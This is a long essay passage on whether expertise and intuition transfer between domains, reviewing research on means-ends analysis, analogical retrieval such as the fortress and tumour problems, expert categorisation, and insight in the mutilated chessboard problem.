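In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine being in charge of Soviet agriculture and having to raise crop production. Political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions and supported them with long chains of argument. Political scientists who specialised in other regions approached the problem in the same way, but their arguments were short. Chemistry professors did no better than undergraduates, and both groups went almost straight to a long list of concrete proposals. The chemists' scientific training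 evidently gave them no advantage, though they may have had useful skills that they could not apply without knowing something about Soviet farming.

Schraagen's 1993 study used a problem closer to the participants' work. He asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink cola. Psychologists who did not specialize in taste were as systematic as those who did, and much more systematic than students. But specialists rated the non-specialists' designs well below those of other specialists. The non-specialists' designs were logical, but many would have failed for practical reasons.

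Schunn and Anderson wanted to see which skills carry over when people can run experiments and learn from the results. They chose the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions. Participants had to decide between two explanations for it. One was that spaced sessions link the material to more varied surroundings, so some are more likely to match the surroundings at the test. The other was that people forget material more slowly when they study it at long intervals. Participants designed experiments on a computer by choosing values for six variables, and the program produced realistic results.

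| | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Students with higher maths scores (14) | Students with lower maths scores (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking general rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment with all scores above 90% or below 10% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
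| Correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

Psychologists who had done little or no research on memory still knew how to use an experiment to test a theory. They also designed simpler experiments than the memory researchers did, which is sensible in an unfamiliar field. More than a third of the students, but none of the psychologists, justified a conclusion about at least one theory purely by their own opinions. Students with higher maths scores were no better in this respect, so general ability does not seem to account for everything the psychologists did well.

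However, the program's results contradicted the theory about surroundings. All four memory researchers realised this, but far fewer of the other psychologists did, even though they used a sound method. The groups were also tiny (the 17 per cent in the table is one person), and the "outsiders" were psychologists working on a psychological problem. Zeitz (1990), in *On the Domain Specificity of Expertise in an Ill-Structured Domain*, compared more distant fields and found that literary experts did better than novices with literary texts but not with a scientific one.

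Schunn and Anderson wrote each of the general skills as a production. One of them amounts to "if you have theories to test, aim the experiment at some aspect of a theory". This has the same form as Simon's rule about moving a rook to an open file, but its condition occurs throughout science. Experience in one field can therefore build productions that apply in others, which is consistent with Simon's theory. However, these productions only provide a way to proceed, and the psychologist still has to run the experiment to get an answer.

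### Methods that work anywhere

In the late 1950s Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that relied on means-ends analysis, one of the most general problem-solving methods. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, the program makes removing the obstacle a new goal and repeats the process.

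Suppose the timber executive finds his hotel chain running out of cash. The difference between the present situation and the goal is that spending exceeds income, and closing unprofitable hotels would reduce that difference. He doesn't know which hotels lose money, so finding out becomes the next goal. This reasoning doesn't require hotel experience, and a person could also use it in a hospital or on the Tower of Hanoi.

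Computer scientists call methods like this weak because they require little knowledge of a domain and guarantee little. An executive using means-ends analysis looks for an action that reduces the difference between the current situation and the goal, but needs to know the hotel business to identify one. The General Problem Solver had the same limitation, so its programmers had to give it a table linking each kind of difference to suitable actions. The method can also mislead when the solution requires a step away from the goal. An experienced hotelier might know that this chain has to spend more on its rooms before it can earn more from them, while the newcomer keeps cutting costs.

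In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) thinks that means-ends analysis may describe the general structure of human thought, but that it does not by itself explain why people improve with practice. In his theory, a person first solves a problem slowly by a general method, and practice then creates and strengthens rules, called productions, that reach the solution more directly.

*Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989) describes a thirty-year controversy over whether good thinking depends on deep knowledge of a specialty or on general strategies. Simon's work supports a different role for each. General methods let a newcomer make a start in any domain, but they work by search rather than recognition, so they could explain why an outsider eventually makes good decisions but not why he would have good intuitions in his first week.

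### Why the amount of transfer varies

Simon thought that people can sometimes use knowledge outside the domain where they acquired it. In *Situated Learning and Education* (1996), he, John Anderson and Lynne Reder criticised several claims of the situated learning movement, including the claim that knowledge does not transfer between tasks. The movement was then influential in American schools, and according to Viadero (1996) the article rekindled the debate over how children learn.

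Supporters of situated learning pointed to Brazilian street children who could do the arithmetic for a sale but could not answer similar questions in a school setting. Anderson and colleagues reply, in their longer treatment of the subject, that this shows at most that skills from the street may not carry over to school, not that children who learn arithmetic at school cannot use it to give change. They cite experiments that found large transfer, modest transfer, none, and negative transfer, in which earlier learning makes the new task harder. In their view, the amount of transfer depends on how many elements the tasks share, how much the person has practised, how she represents the problem and where she directs her attention.

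A classic experiment that Charles Judd described in 1908 illustrates why it matters how people learn. Children practised throwing darts at a target twelve inches under water. Some also heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target appear out of place. Both groups did equally well during practice, but when the experimenters moved the target to four inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better. Everyone faced the same two tasks, but only some of the children had learned the element common to both, which was how depth affects the error. The others had probably learned how far to aim from the target at twelve inches, which was wrong at four.

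This complicates the use of identical elements to predict transfer. Comparing timber with hotels is not enough, because two executives with the same career may have learned different things from it. One may have learned which sawmills to trust, and the other how a business with high fixed costs behaves when demand falls. The second lesson also applies to hotels. Anderson and colleagues report that knowledge is more closely tied to its context when people learn it in only one, so people are more likely to learn lessons that transfer if they meet the same idea in several settings.

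They also argue that researchers look for transfer where it is least likely to appear, by giving people a little practice in one domain and testing them immediately in another. A year of calculus should make someone a better physics student by the end of the year, even though nobody expects a day of calculus to help on the first day of physics. Thorndike and Woodworth also allowed that training might help people improve faster at a new task even if it did not help them at the start.

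If so, an executive's old expertise might not give him better intuitions about hotels at first, but it might let him acquire them sooner. However, *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, an earlier report on the spacing-effect research, concludes that people can acquire some specialised skills with minimal experience of the domain. An outsider who performs well after a year may therefore no longer be a novice.

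### Analysts and executives who change firms

In the best-known study of career moves, Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda tracked 1,052 star analysts who worked at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Stars who switched employers immediately performed worse, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was greatest among those who went to a weaker bank or moved alone. Those who joined a stronger bank, or took colleagues with them, showed no significant decline.

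This study supports specific expertise less strongly than it first appears to. An analyst who changes banks usually goes on following the same industry, so she keeps most of the patterns she has learned about its companies. She loses her colleagues, her bank's resources and her knowledge of how to get things done there, and part of her apparent expertise evidently depended on these. Her ranking as a star also came from a magazine's poll of investors, who may have valued her service and contacts as well as her judgement. The study is therefore better evidence about how far performance depends on the firm than about whether intuition transfers between domains.

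With Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria, Groysberg also studied 20 executives who left General Electric to lead other companies. The companies did better when their needs matched the executive's experience, for example when a company that needed to cut costs hired someone who had done so before. This fits the theory of shared elements if the shared element is the kind of problem rather than the industry. But the sample is small, and it is easier to judge whether a company's needs matched an executive's skills once the outcome is known.

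Selection affects all evidence of this kind. Banks recruit analysts after an exceptionally good run, part of which is usually luck, so the analysts' results would tend to fall even if they stayed where they were. Comparing them with stars who did not move only reduces this problem, since those who leave may differ from those who stay. The bias is in the opposite direction for Eveleth's executives, because a company looks for someone to rescue it when its results are exceptionally bad, and some of these companies would recover under almost anyone.

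We also hear more about rescues than about failures. Suppose 1,000 executives take over struggling companies in industries new to them, and a fifth of the companies recover whatever the executive does. That produces 200 apparent rescues. If all 1,000 executives did this three times with the same odds, about eight would appear to save three companies in a row, purely by luck. Someone who studied only those eight might well conclude that they had a gift for judging unfamiliar industries.

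For a fair test, researchers would need to follow outsiders from the day they are hired, include those who fail, and compare them with insiders at companies in similar trouble. To learn about intuition, they would also need to record the outsiders' quick judgements in the first weeks, before the outsiders have had time to learn the industry.

Eveleth compares an executive who has spent thirty years successfully managing a single timber company with an entrepreneur who has started businesses in many industries and reads widely. He expects the entrepreneur to do better in a new industry, partly because she is used to change and more likely to realise that the situation is new to her. The timber executive may think the new industry is just like the old one and act on resemblances that don't matter.

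## How do people notice that a problem resembles one from another domain?

Eveleth attributes the success of outsiders to analogy, a match between two situations in how their parts are related, whether or not the parts look alike. Someone who noticed such a match could apply a solution from timber to hotels without having anything about hotels stored in memory. If people can do this unprompted, it is awkward for Simon's account, because a sawmill and a hotel offer very different cues.

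The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A discrimination net retrieves what it has stored under the features it tests.
2. Analogous problems from different domains share relations but few surface features.
3. People sometimes retrieve such analogies without being told to look for them.
4. So tests of surface features cannot explain the retrieval.

### A tumour and a fortress

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a problem that researchers still use to study analogy. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of it, both after prompting.

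Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides it into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive at the same time.

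Suppose a person's memory sorts problems by two surface tests:

| Test | Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is somebody ill? | No: go to the next test | Yes: go to the medical cases |
| Are there soldiers? | Yes: go to the military cases | Not asked |

The first test sends the two problems down different branches, and no later test can reunite them. The doctor's problem leads to memories of other patients. For it to lead to the general's solution, the net needs a test such as "Would a force strong enough to overcome the target do damage on the way, while a weaker force would pass safely?" The answer is yes for both problems, so if this test comes first, both go down the same branch, where the person may have stored the idea of dividing the force and making the parts converge.

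If the relational test comes below "Are there soldiers?", the radiation problem never reaches it, because that problem has no soldiers. EPAM adds a test only when it has confused two things, and it would hardly ever confuse a tumour with a fortress, so it has no reason to put a relational test at the top.

The wording of the test matters too. A test that asked whether the strong force would be destroyed would separate the problems again, because the mines in the story would destroy the army, whereas the rays destroy the tissue around them. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the most useful description of an analogy is abstract enough to omit such differences but specific enough to keep the correspondences that matter.

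Even a well-chosen test is useless if the person's description of the problem doesn't contain the answer to it. The story describes many roads, but the solver has to infer the many paths to the tumour because they aren't in the radiation problem. People also rarely think of rays as divisible. Duncker found that more people reached the solution when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

So the first premise is true of a net that tests only surface features, but a net can also test relations. An open file in chess, for example, is already a relation between pieces and squares. Simon's theory doesn't explain how the right relations get into the tests and into the description of a new problem.

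### With and without a hint

Gick and Holyoak's experiments show how often people find the connection themselves. In the table, a hint means only that the experimenters told people a story might help, without explaining how:

| What people read | Hint? | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% |
| Fortress story, available throughout | Yes | 76% |
| Fortress story, memorised among three stories | Yes | 92% |
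| Fortress story, memorised among three stories | No | 20% |
| Fortress story, memorised on its own | No | 41% |
| Fortress story, memorised after ten minutes' work on the problem | No | 35% |

The drop from 92 to 20 per cent had little to do with forgetting, because both groups remembered about 33 of the story's 43 points. The 20 per cent was three people out of fifteen. Two of them gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one person noticed the analogy and used it.

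The last row is more surprising, because these people had the problem fresh in their minds when they memorised the story, and most still did not connect the two. Another 10 per cent had found the solution before reading the story. When the experimenters then told everyone in the last two groups to use the story, the total who succeeded rose to 76 per cent.

Some people who solve the problem after reading the story do so without using it. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, estimate that in experiments of this type about 30 per cent of people find the solution before being given a hint, compared with about 10 per cent of those who never saw a story. If 10 per cent would have solved the problem anyway, the story helps 20 out of every 90 of the others, or about 22 per cent.

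Even these people may have been partly prompted, because someone who reads a story in a psychology experiment and then gets a puzzle may well suspect a connection. Spencer and Weisberg, in *Context-dependent effects on analogical transfer*, separated the story from the puzzle by a delay or a change of setting and, according to Holyoak and Koh, found no transfer.

People do better with two stories. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had some people read the fortress story and one about putting out a large fire with retardant from several directions, and describe how the two were alike. They were more likely to solve the radiation problem, with or without a hint, than people who read one of the stories and an unrelated one. A statement of the general principle did little for people who had read a single story but helped those who had read two. FORRT's entry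 on the paper, in its record of replications, lists a successful replication of that last result in 2023.

In Gick and Holyoak's explanation, comparing the stories leaves a schema in memory, a general description of problems that call for converging forces. A person can then recognise the radiation problem as one of these without recalling either story. This fits Simon's account fairly well, since a schema is stored in memory and a cue can retrieve it. The schema resembles a chess template in having slots, here for the force and the target, but its core consists of relations rather than pieces on squares.

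But the comparison has to be a good one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found conditions that sharply reduced or eliminated unprompted transfer even after several examples.

Comparing examples can also bring back older memories. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, found that people who compared two examples of a negotiation were better at recalling events with the same structure from their own past. This is harder to explain with a discrimination net. The comparison may have given people a more abstract cue, but they had already stored the old events, presumably under details such as a landlord or a used car. If the net tests for a landlord, an abstract cue lacks the detail needed to pick a branch. EPAM II would then choose one at random, and EPAM IV would have to search.

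### How alike must the problems look?

Holyoak and Koh made the second premise more precise. They call a feature structural if it affects whether a solution works, and a surface feature if it does not. The difference between a tumour and a fortress is a surface one, because all that matters to the solution is that each is a target in the middle of something. Having only one source of rays would be a structural difference.

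The first experiment tested students whose psychology textbook had explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, they were given a problem about mending the broken filament of an expensive light bulb. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would break the glass, and a weak one would do neither. Without a hint, 81 per cent proposed aiming several weak lasers at the filament from different directions, compared with 10 per cent of students who had used other textbooks. So people can notice an analogy days later and in another setting, but a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is.

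In a second experiment, people read one of four versions of the light-bulb story and then tried the radiation problem. To change the surface, Holyoak and Koh replaced the laser with ultrasound. To change the structure, they replaced the fragile glass with a different obstacle: no single machine was strong enough. The figures in brackets include people who found the solution after a hint:

| Obstacle in the story | Laser | Ultrasound |
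|---|---|---|
| A strong beam would break the glass | 69% (75%) | 38% (81%) |
| No machine is strong enough | 33% (60%) | 13% (47%) |

Before the hint, changing the surface did about as much harm as changing the structure. After the hint, changing the surface made no reliable difference, but changing the structure still did. So both kinds of similarity help people find an old problem, and structure matters more once they try to use it. Each group had only about sixteen people, and Holyoak and Koh call the results preliminary.

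The psychologist Dedre Gentner, known for her theory of analogy, found a similar division with stories. In Gentner and Rattermann (1991), *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, people read a set of stories and later read new ones, writing down any earlier story that came to mind. A new story reminded them of an earlier one more often when the characters were similar than when only the plot was. Yet they judged the stories with similar plots to be better matches. They could evidently recognise a good analogy when they had both stories in front of them, even though the earlier story seldom came to mind when they read only the new one.

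Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature of a problem, including the relations among its elements, activates every memory that shares it, and that a memory comes to mind if its total activation is high enough. In a discrimination net, one early surface difference can permanently prevent one problem from bringing another to mind. If activation adds up instead, several shared relations can bring the fortress story to mind even though the doctor's problem has no soldiers. This also explains why people rarely notice remote analogies, since most memories of hospitals share more features with the doctor's problem than the fortress story does.

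The third premise therefore holds in a weak form. People sometimes retrieve analogies unprompted, but much more often when the problems also look alike. Holyoak and Koh suspect that most people need at least one pair of very similar elements, such as lasers and X-rays, to notice an analogy. If so, much of the reminding that seems abstract starts from a surface cue, as Simon would expect.

### What experts recognise

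Most of these experiments used students with no special knowledge of the problems. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical principle they would use to solve them. They might put a spring problem with an inclined plane problem because both could be solved using conservation of energy.

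This weakens the second premise. Two problems that look different to a beginner can obviously share a principle to an expert. If experts can learn to recognise conservation of energy in a problem, a net can use it as a test. But every problem in the study came from mechanics, which the doctoral students had studied for years. The study shows that experience can build relational cues within a domain, but it doesn't show that those cues are useful outside it.

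Laura Novick tested whether expertise also affects what people retrieve. In one problem, from 1988, a marching band of between 45 and 200 members has one member left over when it forms rows of 12, 8 or 3, but none when it forms rows of 5. The lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is 24, so the number of members must be one more than a multiple of 24: 49, 73, 97, 121, 145, 169 or 193. Only 145 is divisible by 5. Students had earlier seen the same method in a problem about planting a garden.

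In Novick's study, students with high mathematics scores were more likely than those with ordinary scores to transfer the method from an earlier problem. An earlier problem that looked similar but needed a different method could mislead both groups, though the stronger students recovered better. So experts also retrieve problems by their surface features, but they depend on those features less. Novick's "experts" were students who were good at school mathematics, and they may have differed from the others in general ability as well as in what they had stored in memory.

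A solver who recalls the garden problem still has to work out the answer to the band problem, 145. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish mapping, working out which parts of the two problems correspond, from adaptation, changing the old procedure to fit the new problem. Someone might see that band members correspond to plants and rows to rows, and still not know what to do about the one band member left over. Recognition can supply the analogy, but reaching the answer takes further work, some of it slow, which limits how many analogical solutions could count as intuitions.

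How people learned a method affects which cues will retrieve it. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) studied two school topics with essentially the same mathematics. In an arithmetic progression, where each term exceeds the last by a fixed amount *d*, the last of *n* terms is

*aₙ* = *a₁* + (*n* − 1)*d*

If a body accelerates at a constant rate *a*, its speed after time *t* is

*v* = *u* + *at*

where *u* is its starting speed. Students who had learned about progressions usually saw that they could use the same method for acceleration. Students who had learned about acceleration hardly ever applied it to progressions.

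A likely reason is that algebra courses illustrate progressions with many kinds of example, such as salaries, savings and rows of seats, so students can't tell from the content which method to use. Physics courses always teach the method with moving bodies. A net built from the physics examples could reasonably test first for motion, and would then put a problem about salaries in a different category. Simon's theory can explain both the success and the failure if the algebra students' net contains a test for constant change.

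### Analogies in the laboratory meeting

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar doubted that puzzles and stories show how people use analogies in their own work. He spent a year attending molecular biology laboratory meetings and recording what the scientists said. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists often relied on structural similarities, unlike the subjects in many experiments on reminding. The scientists also used different kinds of analogy depending on what they were trying to do.

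But only two of the 99 analogies that Dunbar counted at 16 meetings came from outside biology. A scientist with a puzzling result usually thought of another experiment on the same organism, or of a similar gene in a different one. Such cases share vocabulary, equipment and biology as well as structure, so they are closer to Chi's physicists, who recognized problems within their own field, than to a doctor who thinks of a fortress.

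Dunbar and Blanchette also found that ordinary people use structural similarities in the laboratory when they produce their own analogies. This removes an artificial feature of the earlier experiments, which counted only one analogy, chosen by the experimenter, as a success. But a person may produce an analogy without retrieving it from memory, by first working out the structure of the problem and then inventing or looking for something that fits. Also, when Dunbar observed scientists, he could count the analogies they made but not the useful ones they missed.

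### One puzzle in several disguises

Simon had studied the same question with John Hayes and later Kenneth Kotovsky, both psychologists at Carnegie Mellon. They disguised the Tower of Hanoi as new puzzles with the same structure. With three discs and three pegs, the original has 3³, or 27, possible positions, because each disc can be on any peg. The disguised versions also have 27 positions, with the same moves between them.

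In one version, three monsters hold three crystal globes of different sizes and pass them to one another. The monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the discs. In another, each monster keeps its own globe but can make it shrink or grow. Now the monsters correspond to the discs, and the three sizes a globe can have correspond to the pegs. The rules correspond as well:

| Tower of Hanoi | Monsters pass globes | Monsters change globes |
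|---|---|---|
| Move one disc at a time | Pass one globe at a time | Change one globe at a time |
| Only the smallest disc on a peg may move | A monster may pass only the largest globe it holds | If several globes are the same size, only the largest monster may change its globe |
| No disc may go onto a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | No globe may become the size of one held by a larger monster |

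Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported in 1985 that some versions of the puzzle took 16 times as long to solve as others. All the versions should be equally hard if people described each one by its structure. People spent most of the extra time exploring before they could plan even a short series of moves. Once they could, they usually finished quickly. Kotovsky and his colleagues concluded that people must first learn to apply the rules with little effort, and that the changing globes make this harder.

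People generally described a puzzle in the terms its text suggested and did not translate the monsters into discs and pegs. This supports Simon's view of recognition, because changing only the surface of a problem is enough to stop people from recognising a problem they could solve. It is also evidence against the idea that remote analogies come to mind easily.

However, solving one version did help people solve another. Gick and Holyoak cite Hayes and Simon's 1977 experiments as evidence of positive transfer, while Holyoak and Koh cite them as an example of people failing to use analogies spontaneously. Both can be right, because someone may learn from the first puzzle how to keep several rules in mind and plan two moves ahead, then use that skill on the second without noticing that the puzzles are the same. A shorter solution time therefore does not show whether the person recalled the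 first puzzle.

Gick and Holyoak report that Reed, Ernst and Banerji found that solving one river-crossing puzzle did not help people solve a similar one unless the researchers told them how the parts corresponded. Most participants said they had made little or no use of the first puzzle.

### Programs that look for analogies

CHREST, the program that simulates chess memory, can add a similarity link between two stored chunks if their contents overlap enough, so that reaching one gives access to the other. This helps when two chess positions share most of their pieces but an early test in the net has separated them. The fortress and tumour problems would not overlap enough unless their descriptions already included the relations between their parts, and a similarity link does not add those relations.

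Langley and Jones (1986), in *A Computational Model of Scientific Insight*, propose storing knowledge under descriptions of how things behave. If a pipe connects two tanks with different levels of water, the higher level falls and the lower one rises until they are equal. A person could store this under "two unequal quantities become equal". When a hot object touches a cold one, their temperatures also become equal, so observing this can remind the person of the tanks and suggest that something flows from one object to the other. Early theorists of heat thought this was a fluid, which they called caloric.

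In their theory, activation spreads from whatever a person is thinking about to linked memories, and more of it goes to strongly stored ones. A scientist who has worked hard on the problem of heat has a strong memory of the problem but perhaps only a weak link from it to water, so the solution doesn't come to her. If she later sees a waterfall and thinks of flowing water, activation spreads from water to the strongly stored problem, and the connection suddenly becomes obvious. Nothing else needs to happen between her first attempts and that cue.

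This would make many insights a matter of recognition. If so, people who have already worked on a problem should be quick to connect it with a useful story. Gick and Holyoak's results did not support this prediction. People who read the fortress story after working on the problem for ten minutes did no better than those who read it beforehand, though ten minutes may be too short to form a memory as strong as a scientist's. Langley and Jones had not yet built a running program, and they admit that the theory does not account well for some famous insights. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, for example, thought of an important connection as he stepped onto a bus, with no obvious cue. He could have had a cue without being aware of it, but if unnoticed cues are allowed, it is hard to see what report would count against the theory.

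Gentner's theory of structure mapping concerns how people compare two situations once they have two to compare. In this theory, people match relations rather than the attributes of individual objects, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Langley and Jones describe her example of comparing an atom to the solar system. People carry over the planets' revolution around the sun and the attraction that causes it, but not the sun's heat or yellow colour, which have no counterpart in the atom. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that a comparison can also suggest new conclusions about the second situation, because people carry over other facts connected to the shared system.

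The original theory did not explain how the first situation comes to mind. Kenneth Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law addressed this in 1995 with a program called MAC/FAC. Its first stage quickly scores every memory by how many elements it shares with the problem, ignoring how they fit together. Its second stage compares the structure of the few highest scorers. Suppose we count how often certain ideas occur in each description:

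| | Doctor | Tumour | Rays | Destroy | Prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation problem | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A routine hospital story | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fortress story | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the counts in each column and adding the results gives the hospital story a score of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and the fortress story a score of 2 + 1 = 3. (The actual program also adjusts for the length of each description.) If only the top scorer goes through, the fortress story never reaches the second stage, where it would have scored higher than the hospital story. This fits the experiments well, because people retrieve things largely by surface features but judge them by structure. It also makes recognition only one part of the process of analogy.

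David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that programs of this kind leave out the hardest part, which is working out how to describe the things being compared. Before Gentner's program compares the atom with the solar system, a person has described both using a few relevant objects and relations. Once someone has written that one thing attracts another and that this causes it to revolve, the match is not hard to find. People have to extract such a description from everything they know about planets and atoms, and they may describe the same thing differently depending on what they are comparing it with. Chalmers and his colleagues thought that a program should build its descriptions and its analogy together.

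They made the same complaint about BACON, a program by Simon and his colleagues that finds laws in data. One of its successes was Kepler's third law, which states that the square of a planet's period *T* is proportional to the cube of its distance *D* from the sun:

*T*² / *D*³ = constant

BACON received only periods and distances, not the many other quantities that Kepler might have considered. Simon reports in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995) that four of fourteen college students also found Kepler's third law from data whose meaning they did not know. This shows that finding the formula takes no extraordinary ability, but neither the students nor BACON had to decide which quantities to relate.

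The objection applies to every mechanism in this section. Langley and Jones assume that the scientist has already described heat as two quantities becoming equal, and the relational test for the tumour assumes that someone has thought of the rays as a force that can be divided. Hofstadter's own group built Copycat, a program that constructs descriptions and analogies together, but only for short strings of letters and with concepts its programmers supplied. Researchers can also study the two tasks separately, as Gentner does, without denying that people have to do both. Still, to answer the argument from analogy, Simon has to add relational tests to a net and also explain how people come to describe a new problem in the terms those tests require.

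### Insight and the missing corners

Simon's 1977 theory of insight, which Langley and Jones summarise, offers part of an answer. In their summary, a person working on a hard problem forms chunks for its recurring patterns and stores them in long-term memory. She holds her current goals and half-finished steps only in short-term memory, so they fade when she gives up. When she comes back, she has better chunks and is no longer committed to her old approach, and she may reach the solution so quickly that it feels like an illumination. Langley and Jones object that the theory does not explain why she comes back when she does.

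In his 1995 paper, Simon connects "aha" moments more directly with recognition. Alexander Fleming noticed that bacteria had died near some mould in a dish. According to Simon, only someone who knew what to expect could have found this surprising. Fleming's surprise then set off a search for the cause, because recognition had given him a good question but not yet an answer.

In a 1990 study, Craig Kaplan and Simon examined how people find a new way to describe a problem. They asked people whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, could cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Most people start by trying different arrangements. One graduate student worked on the problem for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

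Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so at most 30 dominoes fit, leaving at least two squares uncovered. No arrangement can cover the whole board, so there is no need to try any more.

Kaplan and Simon varied how easy it was to notice that each domino must cover one square of each kind. Some people had a blank board, some had a coloured one, and some had a board with the words "bread" and "butter" written on alternate squares. People with the blank board generally took longest, and those with "bread" and "butter" were quickest. The words don't change the mathematics, but they suggest the pairing.

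The people who solved the problem fastest tended to notice what stayed the same across their failed attempts, such as the colour of the squares left over. Kaplan and Simon call this the "notice invariants" heuristic. They regard insight as a search for a better representation, guided by such heuristics and by cues and hints. In this account, the person may have only just discovered the feature that makes the solution easy to recognise.

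This suggests how someone might notice a remote analogy. Suppose a village matchmaker plans to marry 32 men to 32 women, and two of the men die. Can she still arrange 31 marriages among the remaining 62 people? Hardly anyone needs to search for the answer, since there are only 30 men. The chessboard has the same structure, but a person who thinks of it as 62 squares has no reason to think of marriages. Once that person describes it as 30 squares of one kind and 32 of another, to be joined in mixed pairs, it shares an obvious cue with the matchmaker's problem. The person could then recognize the analogy, but only after search had produced the description.
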